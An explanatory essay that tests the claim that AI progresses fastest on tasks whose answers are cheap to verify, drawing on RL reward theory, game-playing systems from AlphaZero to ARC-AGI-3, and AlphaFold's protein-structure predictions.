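# Does AI Advance Fastest Where Checking Answers Is Cheap?

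## What the claim says and what could test it

Verifier's law is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) is easiest to train on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed it in July 2025 in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A verifier is any procedure for deciding whether, or how well, a proposed answer solves a task, such as a test that runs a program and compares its output with the right one, a proof checker, the rules of a game, or a human judge. The law is one explanation of why AI's abilities are so uneven, a pattern researchers call jagged capability. Helen Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives the example of models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

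Wei starts by observing that solving a problem and checking an answer can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes a long time to fill in, but anyone can check the finished grid at once. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking an essay full of factual claims may take longer than writing it. In Wei's most lopsided example, anybody can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a population.

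From this, Wei derives the law that the "ease of training AI to solve a task" is "proportional to how verifiable the ...". Wei also predicts that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose, since Wei gives no unit for either quantity. We can test only whether AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify.

### Five properties of an easy check

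Wei breaks verifiability into five properties. The first is objective truth, meaning that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. People can agree on whether a sudoku grid follows the rules, but readers disagree about whether an essay is good, and this limits what any automatic check can do. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no verifier with a fixed verdict can be perfectly accurate when judges differ over the same answer. If six readers in ten like an essay, a program that approves it is wrong according to the other four.

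The check should also be fast, which for Wei means a few seconds per answer, and scalable, so that a developer can check many answers at the same time. A check can be scalable but slow, like a laboratory test that takes a day but handles a thousand samples at once. Checking the diet is too slow no matter how many volunteers sign up.

Low noise means that the verdict closely matches the answer's real quality. If someone on a diet of bison and broccoli gets healthier, the cause may be something other than the diet. Software tests have a subtler version of this problem, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks kinds of feedback from 0 to 4 and puts compilers and formal proof checkers at the top. It puts program testing one level lower because tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is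 right.

Wei's last property is a continuous reward, a score that ranks many solutions to the same problem. Most benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) lack it because they mark each answer right or wrong. Wei argues that averaging over many questions still gives a graded score. That helps a researcher compare two models, but a model that has failed one problem sixteen times still gets no information about which attempt came closest.

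Wei's example of work on problems with all five properties is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates many candidate solutions, grades them automatically and feeds the best back to a language model as material for the next round. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Everyone agrees on what "smallest" means, a computer can measure each attempt instantly, and a slightly smaller hexagon is a slightly better answer. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem of this kind within a few years. But AlphaEvolve is only indirect evidence for a law about *training*, because it uses the verifier to search for one answer to one problem, and the model need not get any better at the next problem. Wei acknowledges this, calling it a sort of "overfitting" that does no harm when people want only that one answer.

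Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a similar thesis in *Verifiability* in November 2025. He argues that progress on a task depends on how far an AI can practise it, which requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each attempt). Only the last condition describes a verifier in the strict sense, since the other two concern how easily the AI can make repeated attempts.

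Karpathy also relates the claim to the history of software. Hand-written software automated what people could specify, such as bookkeeping, where someone could write down each rule in advance. With neural networks, the programmer writes down an objective instead, and training searches for a program that meets it, so the newer software automates what people can verify. On tasks without a verifier, progress has to come from imitation or from skills that carry over from other tasks.

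### How checks become skill

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model makes attempts, a verifier scores them, and the training program changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For example, a language model might write sixteen programs to solve a programming problem that comes with tests. Each program scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The training program compares each score with the average of the sixteen, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices behind above-average programs more likely and those behind below-average ones less likely. It repeats this many thousands of times on different problems, without anyone showing the model how to solve them.

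If all sixteen programs fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) describes a run where this happened. The task was far too hard for the model, every attempt failed an exact automatic check, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps while the computing bill grew.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts numbers on the problem. If an attempt passes with probability p, a pass/fail verdict carries at most

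H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This peaks at one bit when p is one half, where the outcome is a coin toss. At p = 0.001 it is about 0.011 bits, since the learner could have guessed "fail" and nearly always been right.

Suppose a developer has $1,000 to spend on checking a model's attempts at a task. That buys a million automatic tests at $0.001 each, or 20 checks by an expert who charges $50 for each one. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the tests should find about 1,000 successes for the model to learn from. The expert should find 0.02, so the developer would have to spend the budget 50 times over to expect one success. If the task is harder and only one attempt in a billion succeeds, there is a 99.9% chance that a million tests will find nothing, in which case they give the model no more to learn from than the expert would.

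This calculation leaves out the cost of the attempts themselves, which is often large. Beren (2026) points out in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* that an attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and receive a single score at the end. If each attempt costs ten cents, the $1,000 covers about 9,900 attempts with automatic tests and still about 20 with the expert, so the advantage of the tests shrinks from 50,000-fold to 500-fold. Once a check costs much less than an attempt, reducing its cost further hardly increases the number of attempts the budget covers.

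The model's success rate before RL begins therefore matters as much as the verifier, and it usually comes from imitation. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei recommends having the model copy human solutions until its pass rate is above zero, then letting it learn from its own attempts. Partial credit is another way to get learning started. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports on programming problems that a model never solved outright. Rewarding only complete solutions failed, but the model began to learn when rewarded for the fraction of tests it passed, and the researchers could then switch back to the all-or-nothing score. Partial credit doesn't always work. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), step-by-step rewards gave the model a signal on a task it had never solved, but its performance did not improve.

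### Data and verification overlap

Data is the obvious alternative explanation for fast progress, but its effect is hard to separate from that of easy checking. Labelled data are stored examples with known correct answers, so they also make new answers easier to check. Once someone has paid an expert to solve a competition problem or a laboratory to measure a molecule, a computer can compare any new answer with the stored one at almost no cost. Wei likewise treats answer keys and test suites as work done in advance that makes a hard check easy.

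Verifiers can also be used to make data. *RLVE* (2025) pairs verifiers with small programs that generate unlimited new problems. Its sudoku verifier checks whether a grid satisfies the rules and needs no answer key, so it can grade puzzles that nobody has solved, and every grid that passes is a new correct example.

Still, some data involve no check of quality. Language models train mostly on ordinary text, which records what people wrote, good or bad, and they learn to imitate it. If a task has a great deal of such text but no easy way to grade the results, AI should advance quickly on it if progress depends on data, and slowly if progress depends on verification.

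### Four rival explanations

Wei expected the speed of progress to depend on more than verification. According to *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, which summarises his 2025 talk to the Stanford AI Club, he also expected faster progress on tasks that are digital rather than physical, that people find easy, or that have abundant data. He made an exception to the data condition for tasks with a single clear metric, because RL can generate its own data for them.

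Founder Collective's *Asymmetry of Verification*, an investor's essay on the talk, treats all of these predictors as part of the law. AI translates poorly into Tlingit, a language with few speakers and little written text, and the essay counts this scarcity of data as a failure of verification. That seems to be a mistake. Checking translations would be hard to scale because so few people speak Tlingit fluently, but the more obvious problem is the lack of text to learn from. If every shortage counted as a shortage of verification, the law would be impossible to test, because no case could count against it.

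One rival explanation is that progress depends mainly on data. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* attributes all four of the big breakthroughs in language models to new sources of data. Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), suspects that models have barely become more efficient learners in recent years, and that developers have mostly broadened and improved the training data. There is a good theoretical reason to take this seriously. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one in 100,000, then by Patel's formulas, being told the answer is worth about 16.6 bits, while a pass/fail verdict on a guess is worth about 0.00018 bits. Zhao uses a similar argument to explain AI's progress in programming. Models can learn something from every token of an existing program, while a test returns one bit and is more useful for filtering than for teaching. Zhao still credits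 verification with part of this progress, because existing code is such good training material partly because compilers reject so much that is wrong. If data sets the pace, we should see the reverse of what the law predicts. AI should do well wherever examples are plentiful, even if the output is hard to grade, and it should stall where a perfect verifier exists but success is too rare for RL to begin.

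A simulator is a program that reproduces a task's environment, so that an AI can easily make new attempts and see their consequences. In many games the same program serves as both simulator and verifier, so games are poor evidence about which of the two matters. Physical tasks are better evidence because some are easy to check but hard to simulate. A person can see at a glance whether a robot has folded a shirt, but without a good simulator each attempt requires a physical arm and takes time. If progress depends mainly on simulators, AI should lag on tasks like this despite the easy check, and a good simulator should speed up progress even where the final result is slow or difficult to check.

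Another possible explanation is researcher attention, meaning the people, money and computing power that a field devotes to a task. Karpathy has moved partway towards this view. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a talk Karpathy published in 2026, attributes jaggedness to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care", because companies build training environments for economically valuable tasks and leave other checkable tasks alone. On this account, AI can improve at very different speeds on two equally checkable tasks, and it can do well on a hard-to-check task with enough money behind it. But attention may not be an independent explanation, because researchers may be drawn to tasks with quick, trusted scores, which are pleasant to work on. Verification would then still be the cause, acting through researchers' choices as well as through the mathematics of learning.

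The fourth rival is Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning that is hard for people has been easier for machines than perception and movement, which people find effortless. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) contrasts multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with outlining the cats in a photograph, which they couldn't do until the 2010s. If the paradox holds, AI should improve slowly at perception and movement even where checking is trivial. The paradox also contradicts Wei's rule of thumb that what is easy for people is easy for AI. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers think are worth working on, which would make it a special case of researchers' attention.

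Toner adds two more factors to these four: whether the information a task needs will fit into a prompt, and whether anyone is trying to trick the system. Software is easy to check, but it is also digital, lucrative, text-based and rich in examples, so fast progress there fits nearly every explanation. Tasks for which the explanations imply different rates of progress are more informative.

### Ease, pace and level

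Wei's law is about how easy it is to train AI on a task, meaning how much effort a given improvement takes. Whether AI advances fastest on checkable tasks is a separate question, because pace also depends on how much effort people put in. AI can improve faster on a hard task with a billion dollars of funding than on an easy one that nobody works on.

Pace also differs from level, which is how good AI is at a task now. A system that goes from 95% to 97% in a year has a high level but a slow pace, while one that climbs from 10% to 40% has a lower level and a faster pace. The law could be true of one and not the other, and Wei's wording covers both. "Will be solved" is about an eventual level, while the forecast of a few years for hexagon-like problems is about pace. In another version of the essay, which calls the law the "verifier's rule", Wei writes that the rule does not cover how long AI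 would take to solve a problem, though the passage seems to concern computing time more than calendar years.

The measured pace of progress also depends on the verifier. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports asking twelve models from three years to reproduce an experiment from an AI safety paper, and scoring the results against 14 requirements. On a pass/fail verdict, almost every attempt fails until GPT-5, when the ability seems to arrive all at once. Counting the requirements met shows improvement from GPT-3.5 onwards. The post also concludes that the task would have looked impossible to verify in 2023, because the attempts were too poor for any check to rank them. This is one task with three tries per model, but it raises a more serious problem for the law, because it suggests that tasks may sometimes become checkable as a result of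 AI improving at them.

Wei offers only thin evidence for the law, namely that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also remarks that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. If so, popular benchmarks contain almost no hard-to-check tasks, too few to compare AI's success rate on them with its success rate on easy-to-check tasks.

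A fair test needs tasks that someone chose for other reasons, with the cost of checking measured separately from the progress. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar separation in its model of the economy, plotting every task by its cost to automate and by what it costs people to verify the finished work. One region of the plot holds tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. If the law were strict, one would expect that region to be nearly empty, although the checks people make on finished work are not always the ones used to train a model. Wei's own essay on evaluations suggests two tasks that may belong there, summarisation and translation. Wei recalls that language models got good at both faster than researchers could develop good tests for them, and that researchers then stopped measuring them.

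## Board games and video games

In most games, checking who won takes very little computation. The rules of chess define checkmate, for example, so a short program can recognise it. Yet AI mastered some of these games decades before others, so easy checking can't be the only thing that determines how quickly AI masters a game.

### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

In self-play, a system generates its own training experience by playing against copies of itself. The standard example is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) but no human games to learn from (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

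AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose internal numbers are random. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for every possible move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v. Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly or that the search has rarely tried. This search produces new move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p. The program uses π to pick a move, and plays both sides this way until the game ends.

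It then scores the game by the rules, with z = +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last term keeps the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. The improved network then plays the next games, so each search starts from better guesses and the opponent is stronger.

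| Game | Training games | Training time | Time to overtake an earlier champion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | under 2 hours (Elmo) |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) |

In chess this comes to about 1,360 games a second, which took 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. The finished program played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none.

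Self-play also keeps the odds of each game close to even, which is when the result is most informative. AlphaZero's opponent is always exactly as good as AlphaZero, from the first random games to the last superhuman ones, whereas a beginner who plays only grandmasters learns little from losing every time.

### Telling the verdict from the simulator

A chess program serves as both verifier and simulator. Without the simulator, AlphaZero would have had to play on a physical board. If each game took an hour, its 44 million training games would have taken about 5,000 years, even though checking who had won would have been just as easy.

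The simulator also provides much of what the network learns from each game. The result z is the same for every position in a game, apart from a change of sign between the players. The search produces a separate π for each position, using the rules to work out where each sequence of moves leads. A game of 80 moves therefore gives the network one result and 80 sets of recommended moves. Results still matter to the search, because the predictions that guide it come from the results of earlier games.

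DeepMind's MuZero, published in 2020, plans with a learned model instead of a simulator. The model predicts how its moves affect the reward and the rest of the game, so MuZero can search without the rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also learned dozens of Atari video games. But it still needed a simulator to learn that model. It played its practice games in the real game environment, which determined what happened after each move and who won.

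AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, also needed human data. A StarCraft player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army while most of the map is hidden. A player acting at random would hardly get started. AlphaStar therefore began by imitating replays of human games, then improved by playing against a league of agents that included "exploiters", which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. It reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank.

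OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 got past this stage without human examples and reached superhuman play, using a detailed reward that its designers wrote to give it credit for progress during the game. Checking who had won took almost no effort for either program, but both needed extra help of this kind before the result was useful.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The winner is easy to determine, yet for years the best players beat every program. DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, trained on about 5.5 billion games of self-play. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of that training at $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a website that most strong players had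 already left. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the top-ranked players who faced it beat it.

The difficulty comes from hidden information. In chess, the best move depends only on the position. In Stratego, whether a bluff works depends on how often the player bluffs, and there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the hidden pieces. Self-play can then cycle through strategies without improving the program, even though every game is scored correctly. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program that always plays rock might learn to beat itself with paper, then beat paper with scissors, and then return to rock.

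Sokota and colleagues built a program called Ataraxos that damps these cycles. Its training pulls its play towards random moves and limits how far each update can change it. The pull and the updates are both strong at first, which allows fast early progress, and they weaken together as training goes on. In rock-paper-scissors, the pull would stop the program from committing fully to rock, so its swings would shrink until it played each option about a third of the time. In Stratego, Ataraxos learned to surround its flag with bombs in about two-thirds of its setups, which leaves opponents uncertain about its setup in any given game.

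Ataraxos also has a second network that estimates the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers could train it on self-play games because the simulator records the true identity of every piece. During a match, Ataraxos uses this network to generate likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, then plays out each possible move from those arrangements, looking up to 40 moves ahead. It averages the predicted results and shifts its move probabilities towards the better moves. This shift needs damping too. Without a constraint to keep the search close to the trained network's play, Ataraxos played much worse than with no search.

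The simulator ran directly on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train the networks. Its designers aimed for about 10 million board updates a second. The main training run took a week on 16 GPUs, and all the training cost less than $8,000 in total.

Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him.

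The savings show roughly how much the algorithm and the simulator each contributed. Ataraxos cost about 500 times less to train than DeepNash and used about 30 times fewer games, so each game cost about 17 times less. The reduction in games comes mostly from the algorithm. The lower cost per game comes partly from the simulator, but also from newer chips and other engineering choices.

Easy checking cannot explain this change, because DeepNash's games were also scored automatically. A fast simulator made the later success feasible, but DeepNash had also been able to play billions of games. It needed a better way of learning from them. Researcher attention does not explain the change well either, since a small academic team succeeded where an industrial project with far more computing power had fallen short.

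Go has a similar history. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) recounts that Go programs stayed at strong amateur level for years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts had expected that to take at least another decade. Finished games had always been easy to score, and the breakthrough came from combining look-ahead search with deep neural networks.

Sokota and colleagues also applied the methods behind Ataraxos to other games with hidden information. They set new records for AI in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. They expect the approach to work on many other decisions "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Self-play has another limit in games such as Diplomacy, where a player has to cooperate with people and not just with copies of itself.

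### Generals.io and the silent verdict

In the online strategy game Generals.io, two players build armies and expand across a grid that is mostly hidden from them. A player wins by capturing the other's base, called the general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent that learned only from whether it won or lost, without human games or extra rewards for things like gaining territory.

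The researchers first built a simulator that runs 42.8 million frames a second on one GPU, where a frame is one turn of one game. The previous simulator ran about 8,800 frames a second on a 64-thread processor. The new figure comes from a test with random moves, and training is slower because a network has to choose each move. To check the simulator's accuracy, the researchers replayed 10,000 ranked games from the live site, and every square matched on every turn.

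After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two highest-rated human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public site.

But self-play did not work on the normal game from the start. Random chess players sometimes stumble into checkmate, but the generals in Generals.io start at least 17 steps apart, and random armies rarely cross that distance and capture a base they cannot see. When a training game reached 2,048 turns without a winner, both sides scored zero. Having an equally matched opponent did not help, because neither side won. Checking for a win was easy and perfectly accurate, but the players almost never won.

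Straka and colleagues solved this by moving the generals closer together. The generals were at first only 2 to 6 steps apart, so even poor play often led to a capture. Once the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random player, training moved to a greater distance, and after five stages it reached the distances of the real game. By then the agent had learned to pursue a capture and could learn from longer games.

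The rule for deciding the winner stayed the same throughout, but the researchers changed how often the agent reached a win. They could do this only because they controlled the simulator. They could not have asked human players on the public site to start two steps apart for millions of games.

An earlier Generals.io agent instead learned first by copying replays of expert human players, then by training with rewards for progress during the game. It reached the site's top 25. The new agent won 22 of 23 games against it and lost the other because of a connection failure. The two agents also differed in their networks and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simulator.

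Straka and colleagues tested the reward more cleanly by training otherwise similar agents with and without extra rewards for progress. After 24 hours, the agents with the extra rewards led by 150 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to win about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead had shrunk to 90 points, or about 63% of games. The more detailed feedback therefore helped most early in training, and further training partly made up for its absence. The researchers suspect that the gap would keep narrowing with longer training, but they did not test this.

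### Games that resisted learning

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 Atari game in which the player explores an underground temple. The score is on the screen, and a computer can run the game much faster than a person can play it. Yet DeepMind's first well-known Atari program, published in 2015, scored zero on it, and so did MuZero five years later. To earn any points, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope and get past a rolling skull to reach a key. One mistake is usually fatal, so an agent that starts with random moves almost never gets its first reward.

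Researchers call this a sparse reward, and an agent has to explore to find it. In 2018, OpenAI rewarded an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. One network learned to predict the output of another, fixed network, and its errors were largest on screens it had rarely seen. The agent received a bonus based on the size of the error, so it kept exploring even when the game's own score stayed at zero. With this bonus, the agent beat the average human score.

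Go-Explore, a 2019 system from Uber's AI laboratory, made fuller use of the simulator by saving positions, loading a promising one and exploring from there. If its character died, it could go back to the saved position without repeating the whole route. It averaged more than 43,000 points without game-specific knowledge, compared with about 4,750 for the human players researchers use for comparison. The game had always displayed its score, so the improvement came from being able to return to any point and try again, which people cannot do in most real tasks.

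Montezuma's Revenge lacks Wei's fifth property, a continuous reward, so an agent that nearly reaches the key gets the same score as one that stands still. This explains why the game is hard to learn, and a defender of verifier's law could argue that it also makes the game harder to verify. But AlphaZero and the Generals.io agent also learned from the final result alone. Unlike the Atari agents' attempts, theirs sometimes succeeded. Whether an agent's attempts ever succeed depends on the learner and where it starts, as well as on the verifier.

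NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, was harder still. The dungeon is different every time, death is permanent, and winning can take an expert tens of thousands of turns. Researchers have had a fast simulator since 2020. In a 2021 competition, programs with hand-written rules beat trained neural networks by a wide margin, and none of the entries finished the game.

NetHack gives points throughout the game, but they are a poor guide to progress because a player can collect them by killing monsters near the entrance without getting much closer to winning. Its designers' final test of success is exact, but players almost never pass it.

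Human games of NetHack were also plentiful. By 2022 researchers had released recordings of about 1.5 million, although these showed the screen and not the keys that players pressed. In BALROG, a 2024 benchmark of language models playing games, the best model got only about 1.5% of the way through NetHack on average. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure shows how long NetHack remained hard for AI rather than what AI can do now.

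### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems, released a more recent set of games in March 2026. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes puzzle games played on a grid of coloured squares. The games come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and an AI's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

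A computer can run these games quickly and detect immediately when a player completes a level, but the designers made lucky wins almost impossible. They had a program play at random for a million steps and required that it beat no level beyond the introductory one. An agent that begins with random moves would therefore get almost no feedback from the verifier, much as in Montezuma's Revenge. People could solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March.

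Scores then rose quickly. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. By September its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

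*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the extra software and 70.3% in the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup with 81.2%. The gap between the two setups suggests that memory problems caused many of the earlier failures. A player who forgets what a button did has to keep rediscovering the rules, even if the game clearly signals a win.

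These models also approach an unfamiliar game very differently from AlphaZero in its first hours. GPT-6 Astra turned what it saw into logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game. It could form a theory about the goal and test it, so it did not have to wait for random moves to produce a win. Much of this ability must have come from earlier training.

*ARC-AGI-3* adds a condition to verifier's law. It argues that reasoning models can automate a task when the task offers exact feedback and the underlying model already knows enough about the subject. It adds that building verifiers and collecting knowledge is expensive, so investment will determine which tasks are automated next. On this view, data and researcher attention matter as well as verification.

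Automatic checking may also have contributed indirectly to the rapid rise. The test games are hidden, so developers cannot train on them, but they can build similar games and use automatic checks to train models on those. The designers believe that something like this happened with their two earlier benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours although nobody had given it that numbering, which suggests that its training data contained many such puzzles. The designers also describe how a developer could have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. If developers did the same for ARC-AGI-3, automatic checking helped to create the practice that made the hidden games solvable. Otherwise, the models brought their skill from other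 tasks, and automatic checking in these games explains little of the improvement.

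## Protein structure prediction

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and what a protein can do depends largely on its shape. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional structure. Biologists can easily read the amino acid sequence from DNA, but finding the structure takes laboratory work. A structure prediction program takes the sequence and returns the position of each atom. Nobody can be sure that a predicted structure is right until a laboratory determines the real one, whereas a computer can tell at once who has won a game of chess.

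### How CASP scores a prediction

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress on protein structure prediction, but some may have already known the structures they were predicting. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) recounts how John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists responded in 1994 with a blind contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). It has taken place every two years since.

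The CASP organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures are nearly solved, or solved but still unpublished, and release only the sequences. Research teams usually have three weeks to submit their models, and automatic servers have 72 hours. Independent assessors, who know the teams only by number, then compare the models with the laboratory structures. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that the 2020 round drew over 67,000 predictions from 97 research groups.

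CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, the global distance test total score (GDT for short). A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its true position. The score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of these atoms within 1 ångström of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) If 40% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the model scores 70.

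As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues treat a prediction that scores 20 as largely random and one that scores 50 as having the right overall fold. As scores rise above 80, more of the details are correct. Because laboratory structures also contain errors, Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider any score above 90 competitive with experiment.

GDT has several properties that Wei wants in a verifier. It is objective, it gives partial credit, and a computer can calculate it quickly once the laboratory structure exists, but obtaining that structure is expensive.

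### From near-random models to AlphaFold 2

In the first CASP, predictions for proteins without a known relative were essentially random. The New York Times summed up the second with the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0". Predictions improved over the next few rounds, mostly because researchers got better at finding distant relatives with known structures and using them as templates. Progress largely stalled from 2002 until 2016.

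On the hardest proteins, the best models scored around 40 in 2016, over 60 in 2018 and about 85 in 2020. DeepMind's AlphaFold won in 2018. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that AlphaFold's total on the hardest targets was 52.8, against 36.6 for the second-place group. These totals measure how far each group beat the average. But several groups had improved by using deep learning, and AlphaFold produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

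In 2020 DeepMind entered a completely redesigned system, AlphaFold 2. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT of 92.4 and scores above 90 on 58 of 92 domains, the parts of proteins that CASP scores separately. Other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. The organisers concluded that it had solved the problem for single proteins, at least those that settle into one stable shape.

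### What AlphaFold 2 learned from

AlphaFold 2 was trained mainly on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where laboratories deposit the structures they determine. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) put the total at around 100,000 unique proteins. In training, the network predicted a structure from a sequence, and the training program compared the predicted atom positions with the deposited ones and adjusted the network to reduce the errors.

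The network learned from known structures rather than through RL, so it didn't have to find a good structure by chance before it could learn. It trained mostly on stretches of 256 amino acids, so a single example could show the correct positions of roughly 2,000 atoms, while a GDT score for the same attempt would have been one number.

AlphaFold 2 also used the sequences of related proteins. Versions of the same protein in different species usually have the same shape, even when many of their amino acids differ. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. For example, a bulkier amino acid may fit only if its neighbour is smaller. Positions that tend to change together are therefore likely to be in contact, which narrows down how the chain can fold.

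Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences. They also reran the 2020 targets without two large sequence databases, built partly from genetic material in environmental samples, and the average GDT fell by 6.1 points. These databases contain no structures to check predictions against, so their benefit comes from data alone. Each entry in the Protein Data Bank, by contrast, is both a training example and a known structure that predictions can be checked against.

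The last source of training data was AlphaFold 2's own output. An early version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and the researchers kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of its examples from these predictions and a quarter from laboratory structures. The new network was considerably more accurate.

Training AlphaFold 2 on its own predictions could easily have reinforced its mistakes. It helped because the network also estimates how accurate each part of a prediction is, and those estimates are fairly reliable. In effect, they gave the researchers a quick way to check predictions, though the network had learned to make the estimates from laboratory structures.

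### The cost of checking a new structure

Jumper and colleagues estimate that determining one protein structure takes months to years. Lupas and colleagues had failed for almost a decade to solve the structure of a receptor from a single-celled organism, despite having good X-ray data. During the 2020 contest, one assessor remarked that the group later revealed as AlphaFold 2 was either close to solving the folding problem or cheating. Lupas's team offered its receptor as a test because nobody knew its structure. The team then readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's model as a starting point.

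Programs that estimate a model's accuracy were a poor substitute for laboratory experiments. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, CASP's participants modelled ten coronavirus proteins and used such programs to pick the best models. Laboratories later solved two of the structures, and AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate. Only one of the programs had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein, so the researchers had excellent models but could not identify them.

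AI became very good at predicting protein structures, even though new predictions are slow and expensive to check, because laboratories had spent decades determining structures and making them public. Lupas and colleagues estimate the public investment behind the data at many billions of dollars. If each of the 100,000 structures took one researcher just six months, the total would be 50,000 years of work.

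Wei would count these structures as checks that someone had already paid for, which would make the case fit verifier's law. But AlphaFold 2 needed the correct structures. A laboratory that only marked each guess right or wrong would have been much less useful, even if it had been free. The case therefore supports the importance of data more than that of cheap checking.

### Why the breakthrough took 26 years

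CASP's way of checking predictions was sound from the start, so it cannot explain why the breakthrough came in 2020 and not 2005. The growth of data explains only part of the delay. In 1996, CASP began scoring predictions of which amino acids touch. From 2000 to 2014, the most confident of these predictions stayed near 20% accuracy, even though the number of known sequences grew enormously.

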